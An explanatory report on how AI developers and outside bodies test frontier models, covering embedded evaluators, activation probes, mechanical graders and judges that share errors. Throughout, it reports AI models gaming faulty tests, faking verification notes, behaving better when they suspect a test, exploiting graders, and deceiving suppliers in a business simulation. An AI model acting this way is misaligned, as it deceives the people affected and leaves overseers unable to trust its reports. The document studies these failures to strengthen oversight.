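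Timing is another difficulty. The paper puts the gap between major AI releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit could be three models behind. Findings about a particular model go out of date fastest, because models and attacks change often. Logging systems and approval rules change more slowly, so auditors could examine those once or twice a year and do smaller checks before each release.

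The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking how well they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to their board or an equivalent body. They can give the job to internal auditors or an outside firm. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks currently extend beyond particular models and security certificates to a developer's wider controls.

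An internal auditor could test directly for software independence by choosing a published result, such as the number of faked temperature checks, and drawing a random sample of the original logs. People would score the sample without AI help, and the auditor would compare the failure rate they found with the published one. If the logs no longer existed, or only a model could make sense of them, the auditor would report to the board that nobody could verify the result.

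## Evaluators from other developers and tests of other kinds

An internal auditor still works for the developer, and critics of same-family testing usually want either another organisation to run the tests or a method that doesn't rely on a language model reading a transcript. OpenAI describes outside testing as protection against "self-confirmation". An outside tester or a new method protects against shared misses only if it errs on different cases from the developer's own judges.

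### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so the other could test the models directly.

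Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with plainly harmful projects much more readily than it had expected. It judged o3 at least as well behaved as its own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more things up. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, worked more often on the Claude models than on o3 and o4-mini.

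Outside testing should produce findings like these, but the published results don't show which faults each developer already knew about. If OpenAI had already seen GPT-4o help with harmful projects, Anthropic's result only confirmed a known fault. In a repeat of the exercise, each company could first write down the known faults of its own models and seal the list. Any fault the other company found that wasn't on the list would be one the developer had missed.

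Anthropic used Claude models to run its automated tests of GPT-4o and, for comparison, of Claude. The testers therefore came from the same model family as the tested model only in the Claude comparison. Any fault in Claude that the Claude judges overlooked would have made Claude look better than its rivals. The good result for o3 suggests that this advantage wasn't overwhelming, but it can't show whether the judges missed particular faults.

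### Outside tests of Opus 4.8

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Opus 4.8 itself, but the card also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute and from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the Institute's method, in which the model being tested works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company while testers watch for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also measure whether the model can tell the simulation from real use, and how often it brings up the subject unprompted.

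When the Institute asked directly, Opus 4.8 distinguished tests from real sessions with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Unprompted, Opus 4.8 mentioned in 26.3% of the sabotage runs that it might be in a test, compared with 21.7% for Opus 4.7. In another test, where the model continued a session already under way, the rate was lower for Opus 4.8 (1.2%) than for Opus 4.7 (3.4%).

The Institute has no product to sell and wrote its own scenarios, so it can cover situations that Anthropic's staff didn't think of. But it built its test framework on Petri, so its tests share some of their design with Anthropic's. If a target model detects that the text is machine-written and behaves well for that reason, both organisations could record the same false pass.

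Petri lets users choose any model for the red-team and judge roles. An outside body could therefore use a Claude judge to evaluate a Claude target and, like the charity in the earlier example, report honestly but miss many of the same problems the developer missed. METR was in a similar position when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the July incident at OpenAI.

Tests with a similar design can still disagree. In Anthropic's own data, Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did. Petri results in the same card, from a smaller set of scenarios, showed the reverse. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic seemed confident the Petri result was wrong. It may have been, since the Institute's two tests also moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the choice of scenario matters a great deal. But a developer that always sides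 with its own test when two tests disagree will never use the second to correct the first.

Andon Labs used a test much less like Anthropic's audit. In Vending-Bench 2, the target model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The test is a very long task, a kind that Anthropic lists among its audit's blind spots. Andon Labs did not see the bad conduct in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in earlier models.

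Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's clean result on Vending-Bench to a change in training. It removed some training in business skills and in standing up to hostile agents because it had found that this training contributed to misbehaviour in Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 also did worse at business. If the earlier Vending-Bench results prompted the change, the test had begun to influence training, and the clean result is weaker evidence of how Opus 4.8 would behave in a different business.

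Developers also decide which outsiders can test their models. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic left the Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1.

### Evaluators who work inside the developer

Most outside testers have seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues this is too late. Apollo points out that the attack on Hugging Face came much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testers can learn little about those from a finished model.

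Anthropic's own risk assessment supports this argument. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer host embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

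More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

- Evaluators have editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Developers take in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where their conclusions differ.
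- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited redactions.
- Developers can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff.

Most of these conditions protect independence of interest or give evaluators more to examine. Only the condition about several organisations deals directly with shared errors, and even publishing disagreements can't reveal a failure that every team missed.

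### Payment and publication

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping companies deploy AI. In December 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business.

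In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its own risk assessments. It also stated that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, says that six METR researchers have company laptops and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

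OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. The nonprofit takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

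| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools and offices close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| What the developer can have removed from a report | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
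| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether they were justified | Whether they affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them |

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

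Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz concludes that the arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo's head of research, OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That scope may be too narrow for Apollo to reach a firm conclusion about OpenAI's models in general.

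### Whether embedded evaluators make different errors

Access helps with failures that nobody outside could have seen, but it helps less with failures that are visible in the record and that everyone interprets the same way. An embedded evaluator works with the developer's transcripts, tests and staff, and so may pick up the developer's assumptions. If OpenAI's tests never remove a temperature log, a reviewer of those tests will find the gap only by thinking of it independently. Transluce's permission to run some of its own tests is therefore valuable, as is METR's freedom to set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

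Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to prove them false. This gives evaluators a clear target. At OpenAI, Apollo is examining claims that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. But if a developer never claims that its agents carry out routine checks, evaluators have no claim to disprove by finding faked ones.

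Earlier work together may also bring an evaluator's and a developer's views closer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research in which Apollo tested OpenAI's training against scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer didn't intend. That experience makes Apollo better qualified to judge the training, but it could also lead Apollo to look for the kinds of scheming it already knows.

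Gyges (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

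The point about authority is hard to dispute while the arrangements are voluntary. The social ties don't prove that METR is lenient, and its report on the July incident at OpenAI included plenty that was unflattering. But the ties also matter because people who share an office, read the same papers and worry about the same scenarios may overlook the same things, even if none of them wants to please a friend.

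Goodfire's role is less independent than the others'. It specialises in reading models' internal activity, and its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The other remedy is to change the kind of evidence instead of the evaluator. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "this situation is a test". Researchers can train a probe to detect one pattern, or use an activation verbaliser, a model that puts the activations into words. They can also suppress a pattern and see whether the model being tested behaves differently.

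Anthropic suppressed patterns in Opus 4.8 linked to awareness of being tested. The model then cooperated with misuse, deceived people and left out important information moderately more often, which suggests that it behaves somewhat better when it suspects a test. As a control, Anthropic also suppressed patterns that should have had no effect. Suppressing one of them reduced the model's written mentions of testing about as much as suppressing the test-awareness patterns did, so some of the changes may come from disturbing the model in any way.

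A probe that reads a model's activations can catch things that a judge misses. If the vaccine agent writes "temperature log verified" while its activations indicate that it never read the log, a probe could detect the mismatch, however convincing the note is. But if the agent has lost track after hours of work and its activations wrongly indicate that it did read the log, the probe would find no sign of deception and a trusting judge would also pass the transcript, so both would miss the same failure.

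Probes can also make the same mistakes as each other. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes on models from different families sometimes accepted the same false claims. A verbaliser brings back some of the original problem, because it is a language model and can describe an idea that isn't there.

### Why 5% and 0.1% measure different things

Anthropic used a verbaliser on a sample of Opus 4.8's training episodes and found signs in about 5% of them that the model was aware of being graded. In some of these episodes, the prompt never mentioned grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Opus 4.7 had screened the training transcripts and found speculation about graders in roughly 0.1% of episodes.

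The 5% and 0.1% figures count different things, so their ratio does not mean that the written reasoning hid 49 of every 50 cases. The 5% includes any awareness of grading, while the 0.1% includes only speculation that departed from the purpose of the task. Most of that awareness may be harmless, just as a student can know that an essay will be graded without planning to cheat.

Anthropic also estimated that the internal readings pointed to exploiting a grader about 0.5% of the time. This figure is fairer to compare with the rate in the written text, and it is still five times as high. But the estimate varies with the prompt and includes cases that Anthropic considers benign. It is also an average over post-training, so the rate in the finished model could differ.

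The verbaliser examined only a fraction of the tokens in each transcript, so the 5% may be too low. Opus 4.7 worked from summaries, so it could have missed speculation they left out. The gap between the figures therefore can't all come from thoughts that Opus 4.8 never wrote down.

To find out whether the methods miss different episodes, Anthropic would have to apply both to the same episodes and count the overlap. Suppose that in 10,000 episodes, the internal readings correctly flag 50 cases of exploitation and the written reasoning reveals 10. If all 10 are among the 50, the written reasoning adds no new cases, and capture-recapture estimates a total of 50. If only two are, the internal readings missed eight cases that the model had written down, and the estimated total is 50 × 10 / 2 = 250. The two methods together would have found 58 of them.

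Outsiders can rarely run this comparison. Apollo Research (2026) explains that when developers grant it access voluntarily, it detects a model's awareness of being tested mainly by reading the model's written reasoning, and that more capable models will probably be better at concealing this awareness. An outside evaluator may therefore have fewer conflicts of interest than the developer but a less independent method.

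### Graders that check results mechanically

A mechanical grader is an ordinary program that applies a fixed rule. It can run a piece of code to see whether it works, compare an answer with the known correct one, or search a server's log for a particular action.

A convincing closing note can't change such a program's result, but the program's rule can be too simple. If the rule requires only that the vaccine agent open a temperature log, the program would pass an agent that opened the log for a different shipment. A judge reading the transcript might notice the wrong shipment number. A target can also learn the rule. The faulty tests in Vaid's experiments were mechanical graders, and many agents wrote code just to pass them.

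A mechanical score can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Vending-Bench 2 gives each model $500 and scores it by its balance after a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5.

All three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The balance doesn't reveal this deception, because money gained by cheating a supplier raises it as much as money earned honestly. Finding the deception still requires a human reader or an AI judge to examine what the models did.

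### A different kind of judge with the same errors

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests whether a judge that works differently makes different errors, as developers might hope. In this study, ordinary judges repeated the confident errors of another kind of judge. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas a language-model judge usually reasons before it answers.

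The researchers compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five models used the same written criteria to evaluate 5,003 cases that people had already rated, including learners' essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports how often the language models repeated each decision model's most confident errors:

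| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated the error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected figures are high partly because there were only a few possible answers and the judges often disagreed with the human ratings, but the actual figures are far higher. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Jev and the language models scored 0.66 with one another on a set of ratings of chatbot replies, but only 0.31 with the human ratings.

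This overlap limits a common way of combining judges, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. Jev's confident errors never reach the second judge, which would nearly always have repeated them. Combinations that began with a decision model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight. More expensive language models also helped little, adding at most 1.7 points. The combinations saved a lot of money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

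Some of these shared errors may not be errors. On six of the seven sets that used graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as being generous to learners. If so, judges that followed the criteria literally would all have differed from people in the same way, much as programmers made similar mistakes where a specification was unclear.

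The results on the learners' essays are an exception that supports this reading. Jev and two of the language models matched the human rating 13% to 15% of the time, and Gemini matched it 30% of the time. Decider matched it 47% of the time, or 51% when it rated on a continuous scale, which is about as often as one human rater matched the others. Jev and Decider answer in the same format, so the format can't explain the gap between them. Perplexity built Decider by further training a Qwen language model, and that training may have brought its ratings closer to those people give.

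None of these tasks was a safety test, and an overlap on essay ratings may not carry over to faked records. But the decision models had the same text and criteria as the language models, and at least one of them began as a language model. In the vaccine test, a decision model that saw only the transcript would see the same closing note as any other judge. Giving the existing judge the server's own log would probably change its errors more than replacing it with a decision model.
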